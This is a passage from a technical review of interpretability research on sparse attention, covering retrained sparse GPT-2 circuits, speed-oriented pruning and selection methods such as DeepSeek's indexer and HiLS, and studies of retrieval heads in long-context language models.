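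Other tasks gave smaller reductions. In one, the model must name the recipient in sentences like "While John and Emma were working at the office, John gave a pen to". In another, it must give a plausible end date after "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", and in a third, the next argument name in a description of a Python function. Across these tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The smallest reductions in heads would make little difference to an analyst's work. The comparison is also somewhat flexible, because the researchers tried both zeroing the excluded components and replacing them with averages, and for each model they report whichever gave the smaller circuit.

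Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. For edges between features, they identified which links between query and key positions carried the influence. Accounting for 90% of that influence took 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the other. Breaking down a graph this way took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero and the program can skip it.

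### The opposite of "large"

The main worked example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which GPT-2 continues with "small". The graph for the sparse model has 459 features, or 82 after pruning, and most of them fall into a few groups. One group represents size and is active at "large", another represents opposition, and another responds to text inside quotation marks. The size features connect directly to the output "small".

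In the sparse model, five heads account for 80% of that connection, compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. All five are in late layers, read from "large", and write at the final quotation mark, where the model produces its answer. They work in parallel, so there is no chain of heads to trace.

To find out why those five heads attend to "large", the researchers next looked for the features that most affect the heads' queries and keys. The query features, at the end of the prompt, represent quoted text, and the key features represent size and opposition. (The paper's list for one of these heads swaps the two labels. We can tell because the query has to come from the later position.) At least one opposition feature is active two positions before "large", so an earlier head must have moved it to "large". The five heads then attend to a word marked as both a size and the thing to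 be reversed, and their OV circuits turn "large" into "small".

This explanation agrees with Anthropic's account of a similar prompt and is much easier to follow than one involving forty heads, but it rests on attribution scores. In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the relevant features in the heads' QK circuits, and the answer changed. The same test would be easy here, with only five heads to alter. If suppressing the opposition features on the key side stopped the heads from attending to "large", the explanation would have much stronger support.

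### How much is left to read in a long input

The prompt about "large" has roughly nine tokens. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, a quarter of what OLMo can accept. They ran one longer test, with Llama 3.2 1B and a window of 8,192 tokens. After further training on 5 billion tokens of long documents, the sparse version used about 0.4% of its edges. Its accuracy was 0.919 at finding a hidden sentence and 0.922 at finding a passkey, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for a dense version with the same training. So a model can retrieve a fact from several thousand tokens with very few edges. However, they measured only performance and did not examine which edges carried the fact.

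Whether an analyst could do so depends on how many edges there are, and a percentage conceals that. A position can attend to itself and everything before it, which on average is (T + 1)/2 positions. Multiplying by the share of open edges gives the number that each query uses in one head. These figures assume that the published percentages are shares of these causal edges, not of the whole T by T table:

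| Model | Tokens | Edges open | Open edges per query | Open edges per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | 0.07 | 5 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 1.1 | 580 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 0.4% | 16 | 134,000 |
| Any model with the same share | 100,000 | 0.4% | 200 | 20 million |

At 64 tokens, a typical head in GPT-2 attends to nothing at 13 out of 14 positions, and a person can look at every edge it uses. At 8,192 tokens, each of Llama's 512 heads has 134,000 edges, for a total of 69 million. That is 250 times fewer than in the dense model but still far more than anyone can read.

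These are three different models, so comparing them doesn't establish that the share stays constant as inputs grow. There is reason to expect it, however, because gates don't compete with one another as softmax weights do. If an irrelevant token has a one in a thousand chance of opening a gate, a query will pick up, on average, one such token among 1,000 and a hundred among 100,000. To keep the number fixed, the model would have to learn a stricter threshold for longer inputs, which training on 64-token inputs wouldn't teach it. Retraining the same model at several lengths, to the same loss, would show whether it can learn one.

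To explain one answer, an analyst doesn't need every edge and may only have to work backwards from the last position. With most gates closed, there are fewer branches to follow at each step. A useful next experiment would be to try this on the 8,192-token needle test and see whether it reaches the needle in fewer steps than in the dense model.

### Does the retrained model explain the original?

All these circuits belong to the retrained model. They show how that model copies a letter, but the original GPT-2 may do it differently, even though the retrained model was derived from it and has nearly the same loss.

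The sparse and dense models differ internally. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in each for two tasks and found an overlap of 40 to 50%. That overlap is more meaningful if they compared only a few heads. Two random sets of 10 heads out of GPT-2's 144 would share 7% of their members on average, but two random sets of 61 would share 42%. The sparse model's individual edges matched the strongest edges of the corresponding dense head only 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. The researchers say they intended the method to reorganise the dense circuit, which they consider needlessly spread out, rather than preserve it.

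That aim is coherent, but it limits what follows from the result. The paper suggests that much of the computation in attention is redundant, and a survey by Barez and colleagues, including Draye, similarly suggests that many attention patterns may be noise. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do without those edges, but the original may still have been using them. Applying the sparse model's gates to the original GPT-2 without retraining would test this directly. GPT-2's predictions would probably get much worse, given how little the edges overlap.

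Matched loss and distillation are only a partial answer, since they constrain the model's outputs but not how it computes them. It would be more convincing if the retrained circuit predicted something about the original model that it was not trained to match. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tests this for a related method. The method also alternates between removing connections and retraining, but it targets one behaviour at a time, and its connections run between heads and MLPs instead of between tokens. Across eight models and four behaviours, its circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the best method that leaves the weights unchanged. The retrained circuit gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. In 10 of the 11 cases where this could be measured, it was also better than an equally large circuit from the unmodified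 model at predicting which questions the original would get wrong.

The same paper also gives evidence that retraining changes the mechanism. For sentences like the one about John and Emma, earlier work had identified heads that mark the repeated name so that the model won't choose it. If that account is right, swapping the marked name should flip the answer. The swap flipped it in 93% of cases in the retrained circuit but only 64.5% in the original model, presumably because the original has other routes to the answer. The retrained circuit had also lost three of the eight known backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail. The earlier account therefore fits the retrained circuit better than it fits the original model. This makes analysis easier, but someone relying on an ablation of the original would want to know about its backup heads first.

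In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) raises the further worry that a model may adapt to whatever mask it gets. He trained a small transformer from scratch with learned gates and again with fixed random ones. Perplexity was 48.7 with learned gates and 49.8 with random ones, so learning where to attend barely helped, and the gates showed little about where information needed to go. When he froze a trained model, Qwen3-1.7B, so that only the gates could be trained, perplexity was 10.7 with learned gates and 42.3 with random ones. Letting eight of its 28 layers adapt narrowed the gap, with perplexities of 10.5 and 17.4.

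His gates had their own parameters, which the rest of the network could learn to ignore. Draye and colleagues' gates use the model's own queries and keys, and they leave so few edges that choosing them at random would probably ruin performance on the copying task. But a simple control would be to retrain GPT-2 with random masks of the same size and measure how much worse it gets and whether its circuits also shrink.

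Freezing the model and training only the gates would avoid most of the objection, since the original weights would not change, but the resulting attention is much less sparse. In Aquino-Michaels's experiments, a gate that kept 64 of 512 keys raised the frozen Qwen model's perplexity by 6%. Retraining OLMo reduced its attention to about one key per query at the same length and raised perplexity by 5%. So far, analysts have had to choose between a mask that describes the original model and one that is short enough to read.

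One way to avoid the question is to use the sparse model in place of the original, so that its circuits are the ones producing the answers people see. The drawbacks would be slightly higher loss, two weeks of training, and a slightly slower attention program. The sparsity training would also need repeating, or at least checking, after any later training that could open the gates again. These drawbacks might be acceptable for a 7-billion-parameter model. Draye and colleagues have not tried anything larger, and they note that tasks needing dense or long-range attention deserve more study.

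Even then, someone has to verify the circuits. One test is to ablate everything outside a circuit, but this also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that the test can therefore favour the one of two same-sized circuits that reproduces the intact model less well.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further by training transformers from scratch to be interpretable. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so an analyst can trace a circuit through individual neurons and not just whole heads. Unlike attention sparsity,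 weight sparsity simplifies the inside of an MLP, but it doesn't limit how many tokens a head attends to.

When these models were pruned to the parts needed for a simple task, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has nine connections. In an early MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote and another tells single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron as a key and the second as a value, so the end of the string attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The benefits extend beyond chosen tasks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports that an automated method could explain 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights across the whole training distribution, compared with 5 to 9% in dense models.

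Making a model's weights sparse takes much more computation than making its attention sparse. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense ones with the same ability, and they don't expect to train a leading model this way. For existing models they propose bridges, which are learned maps that translate between the internal activity of a dense model and that of a sparse one trained alongside it. In a small test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a double quote to that of a single quote and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. A similar test would help with sparse attention too, and it might be easier because the retrained GPT-2 has the same layers and dimensions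 as the original, so an analyst could try swapping activity between them directly.

A small circuit can also misrepresent the sparse model itself. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, mostly reproduced the difference in size. It then used the pruning method to search for a circuit that performed an absurd task, outputting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The method found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. For a real task, choosing "he" or "she", one circuit left out the attention pattern altogether. The head attended to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned version. The replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, which may be less faithful than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. The underlying problem is that the method searches for any combination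 of nodes that gets the right answer. Draye and colleagues instead rank components by their measured effects, which makes such spurious circuits less likely, but a ranking can also miss components that matter only together.

Gao and colleagues' most relevant finding for long inputs came from a circuit that counts brackets. Their model uses two attention heads to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The first averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and the second checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The researchers predicted from this circuit that the model would fail on long lists. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so the model can mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The full, unpruned model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake.

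## Sparse attention designed for speed, and what it reveals

A circuit like the bracket counter attends slightly to every earlier token, so a mask that kept only a few edges would probably break it. The best evidence on how many tasks need such diffuse attention comes from engineers who wanted models to run with less compute. Most of them impose sparsity on a trained dense model, as Stream does. Others train the model to select tokens, so that a discarded edge is not used in that layer's computation.

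### Which tasks survive pruning

*The Sparse Frontier* compares six pruning methods that need no retraining. The researchers tested them on nine models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. Inputs were 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, with some runs at 128,000. Sparsity, the share of attention edges a method skips, ranged from zero to 95%.

The nine tasks differ in how hard the relevant information is to locate and how much of it the model needs:

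| Tasks | What the model has to do | When accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, QuALITY, TOEFL | Answer one question about one numbered document among many | Hardly at all, even at 95% sparsity |
| RULER needles, Story Retrieval | Report 4 hidden values, or answer 16 questions about given chapters | Substantially at 80–90% |
| RULER variable tracking, Story Multi-hop | Follow a chain of assignments, or name the item acquired just before another | From 50–67% with some methods |
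| RULER common words, Story Filtering | Find the ten most frequent words, or the three chapters in which nobody buys anything | From 50–67% with some methods |

For a single question about a single document, a small share of the edges is enough, and an analyst can hope to read the important ones. Story Filtering is different because the evidence that nobody buys anything in chapter 7 is the whole chapter, which no short list of edges can represent. If a mask drops the one sentence in chapter 9 where someone buys a lamp, chapter 9 also becomes a plausible answer.

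The word-counting task shows how a mask can pass a test and still mislead. Each of the ten frequent words appears 30 times in the list, and each of the others appears 3 times. A mask that kept a random twentieth of the list would retain, on average, 1.5 copies of each frequent word and 0.15 of each other word, so the pruned model might still identify most of the ten. An analyst who checked only the answer would accept the mask, even though it had discarded about 285 of the 300 occurrences of frequent words that the original model could have counted.

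Attention could be pruned more heavily on longer inputs for the same loss of accuracy. With a twentieth of the edges, models lost about 33% of their dense accuracy at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. To keep the loss at 20%, they needed roughly a tenth of the edges at 16,000 tokens, a fifteenth at 32,000 and a twentieth at 64,000. That is about 1,600, 2,200 and 3,300 tokens per query, so the number per query roughly doubled while the input grew fourfold. If Stream's k also had to grow as the square root of the input length T, its computation would grow slightly faster than T^1.5.

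However, a mask that lowers the model's accuracy by a fifth describes the model poorly. When the loss was limited to 10%, a fifth of the edges was enough at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens but not quite enough at 64,000, so the advantage of length largely disappeared. These figures are averages over all the tasks and methods, and results for a single kind of task may differ.

### How the method shapes the mask

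Two of the methods produce masks of very different shapes. Vertical-Slash keeps columns, which are tokens that every later position can attend to, and diagonals, which link each position to tokens at a fixed distance. Block-Sparse selects separate blocks of text for each block of queries, much like Stream. Vertical-Slash did better at retrieval, while Block-Sparse did better at following chains and combining information from the whole text. A plot of a Vertical-Slash mask will show a few tokens that all later text attends to, but this isn't evidence that the model has thought anchors, because the method can't produce any other kind of long-range pattern.

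Vertical-Slash also selects its columns using only the last 256 or 512 tokens of the prompt, roughly the length of the question and instructions. The mask at an early position therefore depends on the question, even though the dense model's computation at that position cannot depend on anything that comes later. A different question would change the mask without changing the computation it supposedly describes.

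A third method, FlexPrefill, keeps enough edges to cover a chosen share of each head's attention, as *Twilight* does. It performed no better than a fixed budget and sometimes performed worse. The researchers suspect that attention sinks are the cause, because a head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token can meet a 90% threshold with that token alone. Analysts who want to guarantee a minimum coverage should leave the sink out of the calculation.

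Quest, which prunes only while the model generates its answer, performed better across tasks and at higher sparsity. It can reselect which parts of the context to attend to for each new token. It also leaves attention within the prompt dense, so the model may already have moved facts to other positions before pruning starts. A Quest mask therefore shows only the last step in how a fact reaches the answer.

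*Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* tested pruning by inserting cards that gave the right answer, a wrong answer or only filler. Pruning kept right and wrong answers about equally often, and both far more often than filler, so a block's survival doesn't show that it helped. In two of four combinations of model and task, light pruning weakened the cards' influence and heavy pruning strengthened it.

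### Why mistakes at early positions cost more

Most pruning methods give every position the same k. Niu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stem* that early positions need a larger k, because all later positions can use their outputs. In a 100,000-token input, an error at position 1,000 can affect 99,000 later positions in the next layer, while an error at position 99,000 can affect only 1,000. When they tested Qwen3-8B on 30 texts of 8,000 tokens, pruning attention at the first 2,000 positions disturbed the model's final output much more than pruning it at the last 2,000.

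Their method lowers k steadily along the input, from k_start to 70% of that value:

k(i) = k_start · (1 − 0.3 · i/N)

With the same total number of edges, this raised the average LongBench score from 37.5% to 40.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 29.4% to 31.4% for Qwen3-8B.

That seems to contradict the case for giving Stream a larger k at the end of the input, but Niu and colleagues prune only while the model reads the prompt, so the tokens it writes afterwards can attend to everything. They also keep at least 54 blocks of 128 tokens, or about 6,900 tokens, compared with a few hundred for Stream.

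Their result makes any mask harder to interpret. Some edges carry the fact needed for the answer, while others only keep the vectors at early positions accurate enough for later layers to use. A mask doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and testing the model's output can't either, because removing edges of either kind may change the answer.

*Stem* also addresses Stream's neglect of what a head copies. A token's contribution to a head's output has the size weight × ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of its value vector. Taking logarithms turns this into the attention score plus log ‖v‖, so Niu and colleagues rank blocks by

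score + 0.2 · max(0, log ‖v‖)

In a test with 1,024 tokens per query, this reduced the error in the final output by about 7%. It wouldn't remove attention sinks from a mask, because the formula treats all value vectors shorter than 1 the same and the method always keeps the first four blocks. A vector's length also doesn't indicate its content.

### DeepSeek: a small indexer, then attention

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek added sparse attention to a large dense model through further training and released the result as a replacement. The company did this to save computation, not to aid interpretation. Performance stayed about the same, and the first sparse release scored four points higher than the dense model on one independent test of reasoning over long documents.

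In each layer, attention at position t now works as follows:

1. A small network called the lightning indexer computes several queries q_j(t) and a weight w_j(t) for each. Every earlier position s has a single indexer key, k(s).
2. The indexer scores each earlier position: I(t, s) = sum over j of w_j(t) · ReLU(q_j(t) · k(s)). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. The model keeps the 2,048 positions with the highest scores.
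4. The layer's attention heads apply ordinary softmax attention to those positions only.

Suppose the indexer has two queries, with weights 0.5 and 2, and their dot products with one token's key are 6 and −3. The ReLU changes the −3 to 0, so the score is 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 0 = 3. Without the ReLU, the score would be −3, because the mismatch on the second query would outweigh the match on the first.

The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its computation is quadratic, but each score takes much less work than full attention. DeepSeek first trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to match the total attention each token received from all the layer's heads, with the rest of the model frozen and attention still dense. DeepSeek then trained both for 15,000 steps with selection switched on. The main model was trained to predict text, while the indexer was still trained to match the heads' attention,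 but only over the selected tokens. The indexer therefore got no direct signal about a useful token it had left out.

The advantage for an analyst is an exact list of candidate tokens. If a token isn't among the 2,048, deleting its entry from that layer leaves the output at position t unchanged. This isn't true of Stream's masks as descriptions of the original model, or of Draye and colleagues' retrained models, where tokens with closed gates still count in the softmax's sum. All of a layer's heads also share one list, so the analyst has far fewer lists to examine.

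The list excludes nothing until the input passes 2,048 tokens. It leaves out 98% of the text at 100,000 tokens and 99.8% at a million. But the guarantee covers only one layer. Each of the 2,048 candidates had up to 2,048 candidates of its own in the layer below, so two layers give about 4 million routes, potentially enough to reach every token in the input. A token missing from the last layer's list may still have determined the answer through another position.

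Many candidate tokens are also unnecessary. When Niu and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-V3.2, they cut the number of selected tokens by 15%, and the LongBench score went from 42.8% to 43.2%.

Newer versions give coarser lists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses each group of tokens into one entry and selects among the entries, so the list no longer identifies individual tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes reusing one layer's selection in other layers. This would leave fewer lists to read, but the layers that reuse a list would be using tokens selected for a different layer.

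### Landmarks

Hierarchical landmark attention (HiLS), which *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* introduced in July 2026, selects chunks of text instead of individual tokens. Ranking a chunk correctly requires the sum of exp(score) over its tokens, but computing every score would be too slow. Several earlier methods use the average of the chunk's keys instead, which can miss a single relevant token. Suppose two chunks have 64 tokens each. In the first, one token scores 9 and the rest score 0, and in the second, every token scores 1. The first chunk should get 47 times as much attention (8,166 against 174), but its average score is 0.14, against 1 for the second.

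HiLS ends each chunk with a special landmark token, whose query assigns a weight p_j to each key k_j in the chunk. The chunk's score for a later query q is then

q · (sum over j of p_j k_j) / √d + entropy of p

The weighted average can emphasise one distinctive token. The entropy term corrects for the number of tokens that contribute, ranging from near zero when one token dominates to about 4.1 when all count equally. Each position attends to the 32 highest-scoring chunks and its most recent 512 tokens. A selected token's attention weight is its chunk's share multiplied by its own share within the chunk, so an analyst can read the attention first by chunk and then by token. The chunk scores affect the output directly, so ordinary next-token training improves the selector, whereas DeepSeek's indexer only learns to imitate attention.

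A HiLS model with 345 million parameters, trained on 8,000-token texts, found a single needle in 4 million tokens 96% of the time and followed a chain of assignments 43% of the time. Comparable dense models found no needles at 128,000 tokens. The researchers had turned 5% of the training texts into needle tasks, so these results may not carry over to ordinary documents. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* reports that a related design, trained on 4,000-token texts, worked on texts of up to 32 million tokens.

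### Exact zeros

Entmax, like Draye and colleagues' gates, lets the number of tokens vary from one query to the next. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace the softmax with

weight(s) = max(0, (α − 1) · score(s) − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one, and any token whose scaled score falls below it gets exactly zero. In the example "The keys to the cabinet", the scores were 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1. With α = 2, τ is 2, so "keys" gets a weight of 1 and every other word gets 0. Adding 99,995 more tokens with a score of 0 changes nothing, whereas the softmax weight of "keys" would drop from 0.78 to 0.0002.

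The length of an entmax list is therefore informative, since a head that retrieves one fact can keep one token, while a head that averages over the text can keep thousands. However, the list has no maximum length, and finding the threshold still requires every score. A token may also get zero weight because of its distance rather than its content. One common method subtracts a penalty from the score for each token of distance, so every token beyond some point gets zero, however relevant it is.

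A fixed α can discard too much as inputs grow, because scores spread further apart among more tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to rescale its scores with length. After training on 64-token sequences, their model recalled paired items correctly 95.3% of the time at 65,000 tokens. This was a synthetic task, and entmax doesn't guarantee that a model will work on long inputs. DashAttention, which uses entmax to select blocks, did poorly in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, a comparison of small models that all trained on 8,000 tokens with the same way of encoding position:

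| Attention | Needle found: 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | Needle's block ranked first: 8,000 tokens | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 75% | 0% | – | – |
| DashAttention | 85% | 13% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| NSA | 89% | 25% | 9% | 29% | 6% |
| HiLS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The last two columns count a needle if at least one of the model's selectors, in any layer, ranked its block first. NSA, an earlier DeepSeek design, kept its attention almost as concentrated as that of HiLS when inputs grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, but on the wrong blocks. Concentrated attention on a long input is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the relevant text.

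### From a list of candidates to an explanation

Several developers have examined what their selectors choose. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, the selector chose the line containing the needle far more often than distracting lines for the question's tokens. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), every head tended to select nearby text and the first block, which it was not forced to select, and its other selections came from a few distant stretches. *LISA* (2026) shows a similar mixture of recent tokens, punctuation and sinks in two examples, which the researchers present only as illustrations. None of these observations explains why the selector made its choices.

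To find out in DeepSeek's case, an analyst would have to study the indexer itself, because its queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention (*AttentionIndex*, 2026). Kamath and colleagues' method of splitting scores into pairs of features should mostly carry over, because each indexer query contributes an ordinary dot product whenever that product is positive, and the analyst could split it in the same way. It would be harder to explain why a token ranked 2,049th, because the analyst would have to compare it with the tokens ranked just above it.

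The model also doesn't necessarily use every token on the list. The comparison of small models included a version of HiLS with no explicit encoding of position. On inputs of 32,000 tokens with several similar needles, at least one of its selectors ranked the right block among its top eight for 97.5% of needles, but the model answered correctly only 16% of the time.

Few researchers have studied the internals of natively sparse models, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a circuit traced through one on long inputs. The November survey by Barez and colleagues discusses only SPARTAN and Draye and colleagues' work in its passage on attention-sparse training. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note in *Sparse Transformer* that sparse attention is meant to save computation, not to improve interpretability. Their model is sparse in its MLPs instead. Typically about 12 neurons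 are enough to reproduce one of its predictions, but it reads only 256 tokens.

The neglect is surprising, because native sparsity makes one kind of experiment cleaner. Unlike a dense model, DeepSeek-V3.2 always works from a partial view of a long text, so an analyst could remove one token from a layer's list, let the next-ranked token replace it, and see whether the answer changed. A change would show that the token mattered in that layer. The analyst would still have to find out which heads had used it, since all the heads in the layer share the list.

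## Finding the heads that retrieve information from long inputs

Other researchers give a model a long text with an answer in a known place and look for the few heads that retrieve the answer. They examine only the rows of the attention pattern for the answer tokens, so they don't need a sparse mask.

For a ten-token answer after 100,000 tokens of text, those rows hold about 1 billion weights across the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5 trillion in the full patterns. Doubling the input doubles the number of weights in the rows and quadruples the number in the full patterns. The model still needs quadratic computation to read the text, but the analyst can recompute the rows afterwards from the stored keys.

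### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, named these components retrieval heads. They hid a needle in unrelated text and asked the model for it. A head got credit for a needle token if the model wrote that token while the head's largest attention weight was on the same token in the needle. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set the head copied, then

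retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with three needles, 20 input lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten needle positions. In models from four families, only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73% scored zero.

Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%, while masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. In one test, the needle was a sentence that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With all of them masked, it gave a fluent answer that recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. When a model made up an answer without any masking, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the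 first token, which usually serves as an attention sink.

The figure of a few percent depends on the model's design. According to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), models with fewer but wider heads have about the same number of retrieval heads, so retrieval heads make up a larger share of the total.

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its normal answers to the ones it gave with its retrieval heads masked. The model's average score on a set of long-document tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Training it the same way but masking the same number of other heads raised the score to 47.2, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. With Qwen3-8B, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at that length.

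### Heads that find the passage without copying it

The copying score misses any head that attends to the right passage but not to the exact word the model is writing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention the question pays to the relevant text:

query-focused score = (1/|q|) · sum over question tokens t and relevant tokens s of weight(t, s)

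where |q| is the number of tokens in the question. This needs the question's rows, so its cost also grows in proportion to T.

In Llama 3.1 8B, only eight of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Two random sets of 32 would share one on average. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, even though the researchers had picked them using 70 questions from a different task. Masking the 32 copying heads reduced performance much less.

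A head can also find the right text but give it too little attention to help much. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of links between points and asked it to follow a path. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%, but their attention weight on it had dropped sharply, as softmax dilution would predict. An analyst who looked only at the ranking would miss this drop. Increasing every head's attention to the tokens that the query-focused heads favoured raised scores on two long-document benchmarks by up to 25% at 128,000 tokens.

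### Do the heads change from word to word?

An average over hundreds of tests can hide changes within a single answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying test to each token of the answer separately, checking whether each head copied at that step. Their needles were random identifier strings, which no model could have memorised.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, with a standard deviation of 7.7, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. The Jaccard similarity of two sets of heads is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.28 between the heads active at consecutive steps, so fewer than half of the active heads stayed active. The similarity between the active heads and the 20 heads that were best on average was 0.35.

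The active heads change from step to step, but mostly within a fixed pool of 100, about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that a fixed list misses much of what happens, and they cite as further evidence that the similarity drops to 0.12 when they extend the list to the best 100 heads. But even if all 13 active heads were on that list, the similarity would be only 0.13, because the other 87 heads lower the score. So nearly all the active heads at a typical step must be on the list.

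The researchers also ran a dynamic ablation. At each step, they ran the model once to see which heads copied, masked those heads, and ran the step again. Accuracy fell almost to zero, far below its level when they masked the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random. Other heads, including five to seven of the best 20, partly took over, but not enough to recover the answer. This is good evidence that the active heads matter at that step. However, the comparison favours the dynamic method, because it masks only heads that have just copied, while the fixed list includes some that were idle. A similar experiment on two-step questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with a looser score based on attention to the supporting facts, gave the same pattern.

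The model's final hidden state at one step also predicted which heads would copy at the next step, with a correlation of 0.93. Lin and colleagues interpret this as planning. A simpler explanation is that a model partway through copying a string represents its position in the string, which would be enough to predict what it does next.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found task-specific heads in models that count items in a long text by listing them first. Ablating these heads hurt the models' ability to produce the next entry in the list more than ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers.

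### Position encoding

Some models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, each pair at its own speed. A setting called the base controls these speeds, and developers raise it to extend a model's context length. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested whether a higher base leaves a model with fewer retrieval heads, and it doesn't seem to. Llama 2 7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42, and Llama 3.1 8B, with a base of 500,000, had 47. Qwen2.5-7B had 59 and OLMo-2-7B had 87. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

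Masking the retrieval heads reduced OLMo-2's accuracy from 100% to zero, but Qwen2.5's only to 58%. Masking the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect on either model.

Bayram then zeroed some of the 128 dimensions in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, on inputs of 4,096 tokens. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating dimensions reduced accuracy to 18%, but accuracy was still 98% after zeroing 32 random ones. This may be because slow pairs of dimensions can match a query to a key by content at almost any distance. In this model, the eight slowest pairs turn by less than three degrees over the whole input, while the fastest pair completes a full turn about every six tokens.

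His results also show that ablating too few heads can easily hide an effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the slowest dimensions in 30% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by under 5 percentage points, but zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 97.5 points. The choice of heads also depended heavily on the scoring method. In one Qwen2.5 model, the heads chosen by a stricter copying score overlapped by only 14% with those chosen by his usual score, although zeroing the slowest dimensions in either set lowered accuracy by more than 90 points.

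### Scoring a head by what it writes

All of these scores measure where a head attends, but its effect on the answer also depends on its OV circuit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduced a score, LOCOS, that includes both attention and the OV circuit.

Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is who lives in Paris. A head might attend to "Tower" and write "Yuki", perhaps because an earlier head has already copied the name to that position. The copying score doesn't count this as retrieval, because "Tower" isn't the word the model writes.

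To get a score, or logit, for each possible next word, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that word. Let u be the vector for the correct word. Through one head, position s adds

φ(t, s) = weight(t, s) · uᵀ W_O v(s)

to that word's logit at position t, where v(s) is the value vector. In one of Gema and colleagues' illustrations, head A gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so φ is about 0. Head B gives it a weight of only 0.08 but has a φ of 1.3. A ranking by attention picks A, and LOCOS picks B.

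A head may also push towards the answer wherever it looks, for example because the word is common. LOCOS corrects for this by subtracting the contribution of an average stretch of other text. For a needle of n tokens in an input of N,

contrast = sum of φ over the needle − n/(N − n) · sum of φ over everything else

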